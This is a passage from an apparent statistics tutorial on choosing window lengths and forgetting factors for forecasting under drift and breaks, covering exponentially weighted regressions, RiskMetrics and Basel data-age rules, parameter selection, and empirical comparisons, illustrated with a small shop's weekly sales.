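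Averaging over forgetting factors works in the same way. In this table, each error is for the level ten observations after the jump, with a long history:

| Forecast | No jump | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.115 | 1.460 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| Average of the two | 0.073 | 0.097 | 0.466 |

The squared error of an averaged forecast is never more than the average of the individual squared errors, so averaging protects against the worst choice of α. But it doesn't necessarily beat a single compromise value. Setting α = 0.11 gives 0.058, 0.083 and 0.447, which is better than the averaged forecast in all three columns. The averaged forecast does better soon after a large jump. Three observations after a jump of 2, its error is 1.51, compared with 2.05 for α = 0.11.

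Results on real data also suggest that averaging mainly protects against a poor choice of window. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices. Averaging over windows gave a typical error about 3% lower than using only the data after the last estimated break, but only 0.2% lower than using all the data. Smoothing with a forgetting factor of 0.99 did almost as well as averaging. Returns are so noisy that this is a weak test of any method.

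Pesaran and colleagues found larger differences when they used interest rates to forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009. For forecasts one quarter ahead, cutting off the data at estimated breaks raised the mean squared error by 11% compared with equal weights, while averaging the weights over break dates lowered it by about 10%. But for forecasts four quarters ahead between 2001 and 2006, averaging raised the error by 32%.

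### Deciding whether to cut

The forecaster can estimate ζ from the averages before and after the suspected break. It combines the size of the jump with the number of observations since. The estimate is about 1 too high on average, because noise makes two averages differ even when the level has not changed. Boot and Pick therefore provide stricter thresholds for concluding, at the 5% significance level, that cutting off the old data will improve the forecast. The table turns them into a cautious rule:

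| How the forecaster knows the date | Cut off the old data if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| From an outside event | ζ is above 7 | Combine the full-sample and post-break averages, with weight 1/(1 + ζ) on the full sample |
| From the series itself | ζ is above 11 for a break 85% of the way through the record, 17 for one halfway, or 24 for one 15% of the way through | Keep smoothing, or average over possible break dates |

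These thresholds are high. In a large collection of American economic series, Boot and Pick found only a half to a third as many breaks that mattered for forecasting as a standard break test detected. Acting only on the breaks that passed their test gave more accurate forecasts on average.

When the history is long and the date of the jump is known, ζ reaches 7 after about two observations if the jump is 2 standard deviations of the noise, after seven if it is 1, and after 28 if it is 0.5. A small, recent jump is therefore rarely a reason to discard old data.

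Knowing the date of a change from outside the data is valuable, but the older data can still be relevant to some questions. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (Pesaran and Smith, 2024) recounts a 2023 parliamentary hearing at which Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, had to explain why the Bank looked at only the last 30 years when judging the risks to inflation. Pill cited inflation targeting, which had not been in place during the earlier years of high inflation. But until 2019 those 30 years had also been free of large shocks like the pandemic, so a window that suited the policy contained little evidence about such shocks.

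The shop's sales averaged 49.9 in the first seven weeks and 59.7 in the last three. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, ζ is 12.6. If a competitor closed just before week 8, the threshold is 7. ζ is well above that, so the shop should restart its forecast from that week. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.2 and rescaled weights then gives 59.8 for week 11, instead of 54.9. If the shop only noticed the rise in its own figures, the threshold for a break 70% of the way through the record is 14. That threshold is only approximate for ten weeks of data, but ζ is below it, so the shop should keep its old data and check again after another week or two.

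## Rolling and exponentially weighted regressions and risk estimates

A forecaster can forget old data when fitting any model, not just when averaging. An economist may want to know how strongly inflation now responds to demand, and a bank may want to know how much it could lose tomorrow. Both must estimate these from past data that may be out of date, so both need a window length or a forgetting factor. The trade-off between noise and lag is the same as when estimating a level, except that a model with many coefficients gives noisier estimates at the same setting.

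### Fitting a regression to recent data

Suppose the shop wants to estimate β, the number of extra units it sells in a week for each euro it takes off the price. If x is the discount and y is the extra sales, the prediction is βx. Ordinary least squares picks the β that minimizes the sum of squared errors, (y − βx)², over the whole record. If customers have become more sensitive to discounts, that β underestimates their current response.

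Rolling least squares sums the squared errors of only the latest N observations. Exponentially weighted least squares keeps every observation but multiplies a squared error of age k by λᵏ. If x is always 1, β is the level, and the two methods become the moving average and exponential smoothing with rescaled weights.

The exponential version needs only two stored numbers: A, the weighted sum of x², and B, the weighted sum of xy. When an observation arrives, the update is

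A ← λA + x², B ← λB + xy, and then β = B/A.

Suppose λ = 0.9, A = 200 and B = 600, so the shop expects 3 extra units per euro. It then offers a discount of 5 euros and sells 20 extra units instead of the expected 15. A becomes 180 + 25 = 205, B becomes 540 + 100 = 640, and β rises to 3.12. The error-correction form gives the same result:

new β = old β + (x/A)(y − old β × x) = 3 + (5/205) × 5 = 3.12.

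With x always equal to 1, A settles at 1/(1 − λ), so x/A is α and this is the familiar smoothing update.

In a regression, however, the weight on a new observation depends on the predictors. A week without a discount leaves β unchanged but still shrinks A, because the old evidence keeps fading. After 20 such weeks, A has fallen from 200 to 24, and the next 5-euro discount gets 53% of the weight in β, compared with 12% before. After a long run of weeks without discounts, one noisy week can therefore change the estimate a lot. Some methods avoid this by forgetting only the old evidence that new data can replace.

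With several predictors, A becomes a table with one weighted sum for each pair of predictors, B becomes a list with one weighted sum for each predictor, and the coefficients β solve the linear equations Aβ = B. A rolling regression can use the same sums without λ, adding the newest products and subtracting the oldest, but it must store the last N observations.

Software often stores the inverse of A to avoid solving the equations at every step, but this can fail badly when the memory is short. Singh (2026), in *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge*, simulated regressions with 128 coefficients. The version that stored A remained stable at λ = 0.99. The usual version, which stores the inverse, diverged in all 135 runs at short memories because its recursion multiplies some errors by 1/λ at every step.

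### Medians, quantiles and other estimates

Luxenberg and Boyd extend the method to any model that minimises a sum of losses, and call the result an exponentially weighted moving model. Replacing the squared error with the absolute error gives a weighted median, which a single outlier hardly moves. Weighting absolute errors differently above and below the forecast gives a quantile, such as the stock the shop needs to cover demand in 95 weeks out of 100.

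Only quadratic losses have an exact recursion of fixed size. For other losses, the forecaster has to store the whole history and solve a problem that grows with every observation. Luxenberg and Boyd instead store a fixed number of recent observations and approximate the total loss on older ones with a quadratic function, which they update whenever they drop an observation. In their examples, the estimates came close to the exact ones. They did not examine whether exponential weights work better than a window in any application.

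### More coefficients, more noise

Let D be the number of coefficients and n the effective sample size. We can always rewrite the predictors as D uncorrelated ones with an average square of 1, without changing the predictions. Each coefficient then averages the noise in much the same way as a smoothed level does, so its error variance is about σ²/n. A prediction adds up D such errors, so estimation noise contributes roughly

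σ²D/n

to the mean squared error. For the shop's level forecast with α = 0.2, D is 1 and n is 9, which gives 0.111σ². A regression with ten coefficients needs n = 90, or α = 0.022, to be equally precise.

The formula understates the contribution when n is not much larger than D. For a rolling window and normally distributed predictors with mean zero, the exact contribution is σ²D/(N − D − 1). With ten coefficients and a window of 39, this is 0.357σ², while the formula gives 0.256σ². With fewer observations than coefficients, the regression has no unique solution.

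A longer memory also adds lag, so the best n does not grow in proportion to D. Suppose the true relationship drifts steadily, and that each period of drift changes the predictions by a typical amount ν = 0.005σ. As with a trend in the level, the lag is ν/α. With σ = 1, the errors are:

| Coefficients | α | n | Noise | Squared lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 39 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
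| 1 | 0.02 | 99 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39 | 0.256 | 0.010 | 0.266 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 99 | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.164 |

The best α is 0.046 for the model with one coefficient and 0.021 for the model with ten, so the larger model works best with a memory about twice as long. The real difference is somewhat larger, because the noise column understates the noise of ten coefficients.

This comparison gives both models the same total drift. If each of the ten coefficients drifts as fast as the single one, the total squared drift is also ten times as large, and the best α is 0.046 for both. A larger model therefore needs a longer memory mainly when its extra coefficients are fairly stable.

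### A formula for ridge regression

Singh derived a formula for the best α in ridge regression, which reduces noise by pulling the coefficients toward a prior guess. After the same rewriting into uncorrelated predictors, each coefficient's estimate is a weighted average of the prior guess (weight s) and the value that fits the data (weight 1 − s). The pull is strongest for combinations of predictors that vary little, because the data contain little information about them. Every few observations, Singh's method also moves the prior guess toward the current estimate to keep it up to date.

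In our notation, the mean squared error is approximately

cα/(2 − α) + ν²/α², where c = σ² × the sum of (1 − s)² over all coefficients.

These are the noise and squared-lag terms for a level with a steady trend, with c in place of σ². Without any pull, every s is zero and c is σ²D. For slow drift, the sum is smallest when

α ≈ (4ν²/c)^(1/3).

With ten coefficients and ν = 0.005σ, the best α is 0.0215 without any pull. A pull of s = 0.2 on every coefficient lowers c from 10σ² to 6.4σ² and raises the best α to 0.025, because the pull has already removed some of the noise.

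To use the formula, a forecaster must know the noise variance, the pull on each coefficient and the speed of the drift. The best α also depends on the kind of drift. If the coefficients follow random walks, it is about the square root of q/c, where q is now the variance that one period of drift adds to the predictions.

The pull can be calculated from the predictors, but the noise and the drift have to be estimated. Singh's method keeps a fast and a slow average of squared prediction errors. When drift begins, the fast average rises above the slow one. The method estimates ν² by subtracting the noise term cα/(2 − α) from this excess and multiplying the result by α². Without the subtraction, noise from a short memory would look like drift and shorten the memory further. If the drift is really a random walk, the method settles on an α about 1.4 times too large, which raises the error from noise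 and lag by about 6% when drift is slow.

The default slow average has a horizon of 20,000 observations, which suits a fast stream of sensor data. But 20,000 weekly sales figures span almost four centuries, so the shop would have to estimate its drift another way.

Singh tested the method on 27 simulated settings, each with 128 coefficients and 10,000 observations. Its average squared error was 0.306, compared with 0.342 for the best fixed forgetting factor, which Singh picked after seeing the results. A Kalman filter's error was 0.215 when tuned with similar hindsight, but 1.69 when tuned only on the start of the data.

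In forecasts of three customers' hourly electricity use from 324 predictors, the adaptive method's error was 4–17% higher than that of the best fixed forgetting factor chosen in hindsight. The gap widened to 37% for forecasts twelve hours ahead. A long fixed memory suits such a smooth series, and an adaptive method gains little there.

The formula is also least reliable when the memory is short and the model is large. It works best when D × α is well below 1. In Singh's simulations, D × α reached 6.4 during drift, and the simple noise term was then off by as much as 100%.

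### Two simulations with known drift

Vansteenberghe tested rolling windows on a simulated Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and slack in the economy. In each of 500 quarters, inflation depends on its own previous value and on the output gap, which is how far the economy is running above or below capacity. The slope on the output gap falls smoothly from 0.45 to 0.15, with most of the fall near the middle of the record. The regression estimates this slope, a constant and the effect of past inflation.

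The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated slope. Because we set the true slope's path ourselves, we can calculate how much of the error comes from lag and attribute the rest to noise. The squares of these two parts add up to the square of the total error.

| Window | Error | From lag | From noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 quarters | 0.081 | 0.018 | 0.079 |
| 80 quarters | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
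| 160 quarters | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.034 |

Doubling the window roughly doubles the lag and reduces the noise by about a third, so the middle window does best. This is one simulation with one speed of change, so it doesn't show that 80 quarters is a good default for real inflation data.

The large error at 160 quarters is what we would expect from backward-looking windows, like those in the accompanying chart. A caption in Vansteenberghe's text instead describes these estimates as two-sided, meaning that each uses data from before and after its date, but by the same arithmetic a centred window of 160 quarters would have an error of about 0.04. The text also reports an error of 0.049 for a ridge method that penalises changes in the coefficients. Because that method uses later data and the 80-quarter window apparently does not, its smaller error is weak evidence about which would be better in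 real time.

Tracking the slope mattered much more for understanding the economy than for forecasting it. A regression on the whole record estimated the slope at 0.33, more than twice its true value at the end of the record. Yet over the last 200 quarters, the 80-quarter window had a typical forecast error of 0.299, only slightly below the 0.310 for a regression on all data up to each date. Most of the error in next quarter's forecast comes from that quarter's shock, which no choice of window can remove.

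When drift is fast, a forecaster can also cut noise by using a simpler model. Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, tested this with three programs that sort examples into two classes. Each example had 200 yes-or-no attributes, half of them pure noise. The simplest program, naive Bayes, treats the attributes as unrelated within each class. A1DE also counts how often pairs of attributes occur together, and A2DE counts triples. By our calculation, naive Bayes stores about 800 counts, A1DE about 160,000 and A2DE about 21 million.

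Each simulated stream had 5,000 examples. After every tenth example, the probabilities behind half of the informative attributes shifted by a fixed amount. Each program classified the next example before learning from it, with a window of 20, 50 or 500 examples. These are the error rates with the best of the three windows, averaged over at least 100 runs:

| Shift | Naive Bayes | A1DE | A2DE |
|---|---|---|---|
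| 0.05 (fast) | 25.3% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| 0.01 (medium) | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.0005 (slow) | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The simplest program did best under fast drift and the most complex one under slow drift. Faster drift generally called for a shorter window, but A1DE and A2DE did better with slower forgetting when drift was fast. Zaidi and colleagues explain that no window let these programs estimate the changing probabilities well, so they did best by learning the few that never changed. A long best window can therefore mean either that the series is stable or that the model is too complex to follow its changes.

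With exponential weights, the three programs ranked in the same order at every drift speed. Under fast drift, exponential weights lowered the error of naive Bayes to 18.6%. This isn't clear evidence that exponential weights work better than windows, because the fastest decay that Zaidi and colleagues tried matches a window of only 13 examples, shorter than any window they tested. They chose the three drift speeds because the differences were clear there. At a shift of 0.02, the best forgetting rate was less clear.

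### Volatility and RiskMetrics

A bank's risk estimate depends on volatility, the standard deviation of returns. Daily returns average close to zero, so an analyst can estimate their variance by averaging squared returns. Exponential smoothing does this with

new variance = λ × old variance + (1 − λ) × (latest return)².

RiskMetrics, a widely used system for measuring financial risk, sets λ = 0.94 for daily data. This gives the data an average age of 0.94/0.06 = 15.7 trading days, a half-life of 11.2 days and an effective sample size of 32. For monthly data the system uses 0.97, which has a half-life of almost two years. Converting the daily setting to a monthly one would instead give about 0.94²¹ = 0.27.

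Volatility estimates based on 32 effective observations are noisy. If returns are normally distributed, a squared return has variance 2σ⁴, so the standard error is √(2/32) = 25% for the estimated variance and about 12% for volatility. Real returns have more extreme values than the normal distribution, so both errors are larger in practice.

In exchange, the estimate reacts quickly. Suppose volatility has been 1% a day and the market then falls 5%. The estimated variance becomes 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, so volatility jumps to 1.56%. An equally weighted window of 250 days would raise volatility to only 1.05%, but would keep that day's effect for a year and then drop it all at once.

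Banks often need to know how large a rare loss could be. In 32 effective observations, we would expect only 0.3 losses beyond the threshold for the worst 1%, far too few to estimate that threshold directly. RiskMetrics estimates it from volatility instead. According to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*, the system assumes that an exponentially weighted average gives the best volatility estimates and that returns are normally distributed. The second assumption lets it convert volatility into the size of a rare loss, but can understate that loss if extreme returns are common.

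Forgetting old data quickly also makes portfolio risk hard to estimate. That risk depends on how assets move together, and 100 assets have 5,050 variances and covariances. With an equally weighted window of 32 days, some combinations of the 100 assets appear to have no risk because there are fewer days than assets. With exponential weights and λ = 0.94, some combinations look almost riskless. One remedy, used by Luxenberg and Boyd, is to add a penalty. They update the covariances with the usual recursion, then fit a simpler pattern to them in which most pairs of assets have no direct link.

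### The Basel rule on the age of data

The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its older rules for market risk let approved banks calculate their own value-at-risk, a loss that the portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. The Basel Committee (2005) required these banks to use at least one year of data and, if they weighted the data, to keep the "weighted average time lag" of the observations at six months or more. The BIS text of Basel 2.5, a later revision, repeated the requirement.

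This is a limit on the average age of the data, so we can turn it into a limit on λ. Six months is about 125 trading days. Setting λ/(1 − λ) to at least 125 gives

λ ≥ 125/126 = 0.992.

The matched window is 2 × 125 + 1 = 251 days, almost exactly one trading year, so the two parts of the rule agree. RiskMetrics' daily setting falls far short, with an average age only an eighth of the minimum:

| | λ = 0.94 | λ = 0.992 |
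|---|---|---|
| Average age | 15.7 days | 125 days |
| Half-life | 11.2 days | 87 days |
| Effective sample size | 32 | 251 |
| Standard error of volatility | 12% | 4.5% |
| Volatility after the 5% fall | 1.56% | 1.09% |

A bank also needed several years of data to comply using this λ. With the same weights on only one year of returns, the average age would be about 85 days, because the oldest observations would be missing. With exactly one year of data, only equal weights give an average age close to six months.

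The rule is no longer part of the Basel standards, and the Basel Committee now lists its *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (2005) as superseded. The current chapter, *Internal models approach*, has applied since January 2023 and replaces value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Banks calculate expected shortfall from the latest 12 months and from the most severe 12 months in a history that goes back to at least 2007. They must weight the observations in the severe period equally, but the rules for expected shortfall set no minimum average lag.

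The new chapter still has a six-month minimum, but it now applies to the length of the data window. If volatility surges, a supervisor may require a shorter period of current data, but not below that minimum. Data in an equally weighted six-month window have an average age of only three months. Countries put Basel standards into law on their own schedules, so a bank should check whether its national rules still contain the older limit.

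## Choosing the setting from past data

A forecaster can try each setting on past data and keep the one that would have forecast best. This works well when the record is long or when many similar series can share one setting. With a single short series, one or two unusual observations can determine which setting is chosen.

### Grid search

1. List the candidate settings. The error depends on the ratio between settings more than on the difference, so α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 are enough for a first look.
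2. Set aside the latest part of the record for testing.
3. In the earlier part, forecast each observation from the data before it, once with every setting.
4. Score all the settings on the same dates. A five-week window gives its first forecast in week 6, so a one-week window should also be scored from week 6 on.
5. Choose the setting with the smallest mean squared error. Then forecast the later data with it, moving the forecast date forward one period at a time and using only what was known on each date.

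The last step matters because the lowest error among many candidates is partly luck.

Suppose the shop chooses its setting after week 10, and that sales in the next ten weeks are 57, 61, 62, 58, 56, 60, 59, 63, 60 and 57. These are the mean squared errors before and after the choice:

| Setting | Weeks 6–10 | Weeks 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 43.4 | 23.7 |
| α = 0.2 | 37.6 | 10.9 |
| α = 0.3 | 31.7 | 7.6 |
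| α = 0.4 | 26.6 | 7.0 |
| α = 0.6 | 19.8 | 7.8 |
| α = 0.8 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| α = 1 (or N = 1) | 15.8 | 9.7 |
| N = 2 | 21.5 | 9.9 |
| N = 3 | 26.5 | 7.8 |
| N = 5 | 37.4 | 6.4 |

In the first period, the error keeps falling as α rises to 1, so the search picks α = 1, which simply repeats last week's sales as the forecast. The cause is the rise in sales in weeks 8 and 9. With α = 0.2, those two weeks contribute 77% of the squared error, and only a forecast that adapts very quickly can limit it. Once sales settle near 59, α = 1 does 38% worse than α = 0.4, and the five-week window goes from one of the worst settings to the best.

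If the shop switches to the five-week window, it can't expect an error of 6.4, because it would have chosen that window based on the test results. It needs new data to find out how well the window forecasts.

### Likelihood and information criteria

Statistical software often estimates α by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. In Snyder's version of the model, each observation is the previous level plus an independent error. If the errors are normal with variance s², and S is the sum of the n squared one-step errors, the log-likelihood is

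−(n/2) ln(2πs²) − S/(2s²).

If the forecast errors are independent and normal with mean zero and variance s², then for any α the likelihood is highest when s² = S/n, where S is the sum of the n squared errors. The log-likelihood is then −(n/2)(ln(2πS/n) + 1), which rises as S falls. For a given starting level, the maximum-likelihood α is therefore the one that minimizes S, and a fine enough grid search finds the same value.

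The likelihood also gives a range of plausible values for α. An approximate 95% range contains every α for which n × ln(S/S_min) is below 3.84, where S_min is the smallest sum of squares. For the shop's forecasts of weeks 2 to 10, S_min is about 131.5, at α = 0.8, so the range includes every α with S below 201.5, from about 0.26 to 1. Ten more weeks of sales barely narrow the range, raising its lower end to about 0.3.

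Information criteria add a penalty for each estimated parameter in a model. The best known is Akaike's, or AIC, which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Svetunkov and Petropoulos use it to choose the window length, N, in the model described earlier, for which a moving average is the best forecast. They count two parameters, the common weight and the error variance, whatever the window length. The penalty is therefore the same for every N, and AIC selects the window with the smallest mean squared error.

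The comparison is fair only if every window is fitted to the same observations. A 12-month window normally needs a full year of data before it can produce a forecast. Svetunkov and Petropoulos avoid this by backcasting: they run the model backward from the end of the series to reconstruct its state before the first observation. They repeat the forward and backward runs until the result stops changing.

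The AIC penalty matters when the models have different numbers of parameters, for example when the forecaster considers adding a trend. To improve AIC, an extra parameter has to lower the mean squared error by 7.7% with 25 observations, but only by 2% with 100.

### Short series and estimates at 0 or 1

Matsubara and colleagues prove that the least-squares estimate of α approaches the true value as the record grows, if the series really follows the smoothing model. For ordinary numbers, the standard error in a long record is approximately

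√(α(2 − α)/n).

If the true α is 0.2, the standard error of its estimate is 0.06 with 100 observations and 0.12 with 25. The range within two standard errors of 0.2 is 0.08 to 0.32 with 100 observations, but it stretches from below zero to 0.44 with 25.

These errors reduce accuracy less than their size suggests, because forecast error changes little near the best α. Estimating one parameter from n observations raises the one-step error variance by a fraction of about 1/n on average, or 4% with 25 observations. Halving or doubling an ideal α of 0.2 raises it by 5% to 6%, as we found earlier. So with fewer than about 20 observations, a guess within a factor of two of the right value can do as well as an estimate. The 1/n rule is an approximation for long records, and it probably understates the error added by estimating α from so few observations.

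Short records also push estimates of α to 0 or 1. If the level moves little during the record, the best fit can be α = 0, and the forecast then never leaves its starting value. As we saw, setting α too low is the riskier mistake. A single jump can instead produce an estimate of 1. The α that minimized the shop's squared errors since week 2 was about 0.1 at the end of week 7 and 0.8 three weeks later.

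An estimate at either end of the allowed range is a reason to look at a plot of the data, since a jump, an unmodelled trend or a lack of data may be the cause. If the forecaster has many similar series, it often helps to scale their errors to a comparable size, add them up, and choose one setting for all the series.

Another safeguard is a ceiling on α. Johnston and Boylan argued for a limit of 0.5, to which Gardner objected. In the local-level model, α = 0.5 gives a one-step error variance of (4/3)(1 + q) times the noise variance. No other α does better when q = 0.5, but the variance is 7% above the minimum at q = 2 and 33% above it for a pure random walk, which has no noise. A ceiling of 0.5 would have reduced the shop's error in weeks 11 to 20 from 9.7 to 7.3, though. A ceiling makes sense when a high estimate of α rests on a few observations, but it should be dropped when a long record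 consistently gives estimates near 0.8.

Gardner also opposes choosing parameters arbitrarily, while Svetunkov and Petropoulos doubt that an extensive search for the best α necessarily improves forecasts of series without a trend. I don't think these positions conflict much. A search is worth doing because an arbitrary value may be far from the best one, but finding the best value to two decimal places adds little.

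### Tests on real series

Svetunkov and Petropoulos tested automatic selection on monthly sales from a multinational pharmaceutical company. They started with 1,101 series of 25 months each and kept the 664 that had valid data and passed either of two tests for having no trend. The first forecasts used 15 months of data and covered the next three months. They then added one month of data at a time, choosing the settings again and making new forecasts each time, for eight forecast dates in all.

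Their scaled error divides the average absolute error by the average absolute month-to-month change in the data used for fitting. These are the results one month ahead:

| Method | Scaled error |
|---|---|
| Moving average, window chosen by AIC | 0.790 |
| Exponential smoothing, α estimated | 0.807 |
| Average of the whole series | 0.867 |
| Autoregression with freely estimated weights | 0.951 |
| Last value | 1.037 |

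The chosen window beat smoothing by about 2%. But when Svetunkov and Petropoulos ranked the methods on each series, the window, smoothing and the overall average did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The last value and the autoregression were significantly worse.

The gap was larger for three-month totals, which matter more for ordering stock. The scaled errors were 1.631 for the window and 1.720 for smoothing. The window's 95% prediction intervals contained 94.3% of the totals, compared with 92.6% for smoothing, but they were also about 6% wider.

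Choosing the window separately for each series achieved little. Averaged over the three horizons, its scaled error was 0.813, while fixed windows of 4 to 15 months scored between 0.815 and 0.850. Only very short windows did badly, with 1.047 for a single month. By squared error, the chosen window was worse than every fixed window from 4 to 15 months (0.189 compared with 0.172 to 0.187). A company that used 12 months for every series would have forecast almost as accurately by scaled error and more accurately by squared error, though it would have had to settle on 12 months beforehand.

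The selected windows were most often 12 to 16 months long. Svetunkov and Petropoulos converted them into values of α using the formula for the best settings when the level drifts. In more than 92% of cases, the converted α was higher than the one estimated for smoothing. A 12-month window converts to 0.13, so many of the smoothing estimates must have been close to zero. Each series had 15 to 22 observations, so we would expect these estimates to be unreliable, which may explain part of the window's advantage.

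In the first M-competition, a forecasting contest with 1,001 business, economic and demographic series, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues also chose N and α from past data, by minimizing the squared one-step error (*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, 1982). They held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series for testing. According to Svetunkov and Petropoulos, the moving average and exponential smoothing had very similar percentage errors, with the moving average slightly ahead on monthly data.

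Some other choices made little difference on the same series. Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, fitted simple smoothing with five kinds of starting value and five measures of error, from absolute to cubed errors. The average percentage error on later data was always close to 17%, varying by at most 0.3 percentage points. Even starting from zero did little harm, presumably because the starting value had little weight left by the time the test began. Holt's trend method was much more sensitive to these choices, with errors between 18.7% and 30.5%. A forecaster using simple smoothing can therefore minimise squared errors without worrying much about the alternatives. Makridakis and Hibon always fitted α, so they didn't test whether a fixed value would have done as well.

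Exponential weights did best in a study of ocean temperatures. In *Multivariate postprocessing methods for high-dimensional seasonal weather forecasts*, Heinrich, Hellton and colleagues (2019) corrected a Norwegian climate model's forecasts, which are systematically too warm in some places and too cold in others. For each location and calendar month, they averaged the model's errors in earlier years and subtracted the result from the new forecast. The bias drifts as the climate warms, so they had to decide how many years to average.

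No location had more than about 30 years of data for a given month, so Heinrich and colleagues chose one setting for all 42,000 locations and all twelve months. They chose it again each year using forecasts of earlier years. For 2017, the best window was 12 years. The best exponential weights fell by about 10% a year, which corresponds to a matched window of 18 years. Over the test years from 2001 to 2016, the mean squared error was 0.223 with windows and 0.220 with exponential weights.

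That is an improvement of just over 1%, but it was highly significant in a test with about eight million forecasts. Neighbouring locations tend to share errors, though, so there were far fewer independent comparisons. A regression with separate coefficients for each location and month, about a million parameters, scored 0.227. Windows and exponential weights performed almost equally well for estimating the variance of the errors, and both worked best with a longer memory.

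### Learning the shape of the weights

A search can cover more than one parameter, so the forecaster doesn't have to settle for exponential weights. Bennett and Clarkson (2022), in *Time Series Prediction under Distribution Shift using Differentiable Forgetting*, used weights of the form

exp(−ατ − βτ² − γ ln(τ + 1)),

where τ is the age of an observation. (Here α, β and γ are just three numbers to be learned, and α is not the smoothing parameter.) With β and γ at zero the weights are exponential. Other values make them fall faster or more slowly at particular ages.

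A grid over three parameters is slow to search. Bennett and Clarkson instead calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error on a recent validation period, adjust the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. They restart the search from five random points because it can get stuck.

Tests of the method used simulated series in which each value depends on the one before. When that dependence drifted steadily, the mean squared error, in thousandths, was 2.80 with the flexible weights, 3.00 with exponential weights from a grid search, 3.10 with a window and 17.2 with no forgetting. Noise alone accounts for 2.5, so the flexible weights removed about 40% of the avoidable error that exponential weights left. When the dependence never changed, the flexible weights did slightly worse than no forgetting, with an error of 2.57 compared with 2.54.

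The search can also miss a good setting. When Bennett and Clarkson used it to fit ordinary exponential weights to the drifting series, the error was 17.2, as bad as with no forgetting, although the grid search had found a value that gave 3.00. For a single parameter, a grid search takes little computation and is much safer.

### Keeping the longest window without a detectable change

All the methods so far choose a setting that did well on average. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, choose a new window on each date instead, and keep the longest one in which they detect no change. The procedure is:

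1. Take a candidate window and fit the estimate to it.
2. Take a shorter window ending on the same date, and fit a second estimate to that.
3. Calculate how much worse the first estimate fits the data in the shorter window. For a mean with squared errors, this is the squared difference between the two averages.
4. Find out how large a difference chance could produce. Draw observations at random from the shorter window, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Refit the estimate to them and calculate how much worse it fits the original data. Repeat this several hundred times and take the 90th percentile as the threshold.
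5. Reject the candidate if the difference exceeds the threshold for any shorter window. Use the longest candidate that survives.

If neighbouring observations are related, as in financial data, step 4 draws blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones.

We can try this on the shop's first ten weeks, allowing no window shorter than three weeks. The ten-week average is 52.8 and the three-week average is 59.7, so the squared difference is 47. Redrawing the three latest values, 58, 61 and 60, gives a threshold of 1. The ten-week window fails, as does every other window longer than three weeks. We have no shorter window to compare with the three-week one, so we use it, and the forecast is 59.7.

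But three values that happen to lie close together are a poor guide to the shop's usual noise. If we require at least five weeks in every window, we compare 52.8 with 55.8. The squared difference is 9, which is below the threshold of about 13, so the ten-week window passes all its comparisons and the forecast is 52.8. With a record this short, the choice of window depends almost entirely on the minimum length we set.

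Li and colleagues worked with much longer records. In one simulation, they estimated the loss that should be exceeded only 5% of the time, using a series of 2,000 returns whose mean jumped halfway through. Their method had a mean squared error of 0.019, compared with 0.028 for a fixed window of 250 and 0.125 for the whole record. It had no advantage over the fixed window when the mean drifted as a random walk (0.0279 compared with 0.0277). With another kind of gradual drift, the fixed window was about 12% better.

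They then forecast the risk of daily losses on the S&P 500 from the end of 2006 to October 2025. Their average score was 3.9% better than that of a 250-day window. An earlier version of the method, which sets the threshold by a formula, did better during the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and a 750-day window did slightly better during the tariff turmoil of 2025.

This result is hard to interpret. Some of the gain may come just from allowing windows shorter than 250 days, the shortest fixed window in the comparison. Li and colleagues also didn't include exponential weights, which banks have used for the same purpose for decades. The 90% threshold applies to each comparison separately, and a long candidate window goes through many comparisons, so its overall risk of being falsely rejected is higher than 10%.

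Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, proposes another method for regressions that summarise many economic variables in a few common factors. It first fits a long window, letting the coefficients change in a straight line, to estimate their current values. It then picks the shorter window whose forecast is closest to the forecast from that first fit. For the shop, a straight line through all ten weeks ends at 58.8, and the average of the last three weeks is closest to that. The method targets the current error instead of the average past error, but a poor window can match the first fit by coincidence. Djogbenou's theory assumes smooth change, and the evidence so far comes from simulations.

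### Combining several memories

A forecaster can also run several memories side by side and keep adjusting how much each one counts. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, did this for French electricity demand. They began with seven forecasting models trained on data from 2012 to 2018, which they did not retrain. Each day, the method takes these steps:

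1. Collect the seven models' forecasts for the day.
2. Correct them with exponentially weighted regressions, which predict actual demand from the seven forecasts and a constant. There are 15 such regressions, with nominal memories from 20 to 5,000 days, each about one and a half times as long as the one before. A sixteenth never forgets.
3. Combine all 23 forecasts, the seven original and 16 corrected ones, into a weighted average.
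4. When the actual demand is known, update the regressions and give each forecast a credit of 2(c − y)(c − f), where c is the combined forecast, y the actual demand and f the individual forecast.
5. Add up each forecast's credits since the start. Those with a negative total get no weight the next day, and the others get weights in proportion to their totals.

Suppose the combined forecast was 50 gigawatts and demand was 48. A forecast of 49 gets a credit of 4, because moving the combined forecast toward it would have reduced the error, and a forecast of 51 gets −4.

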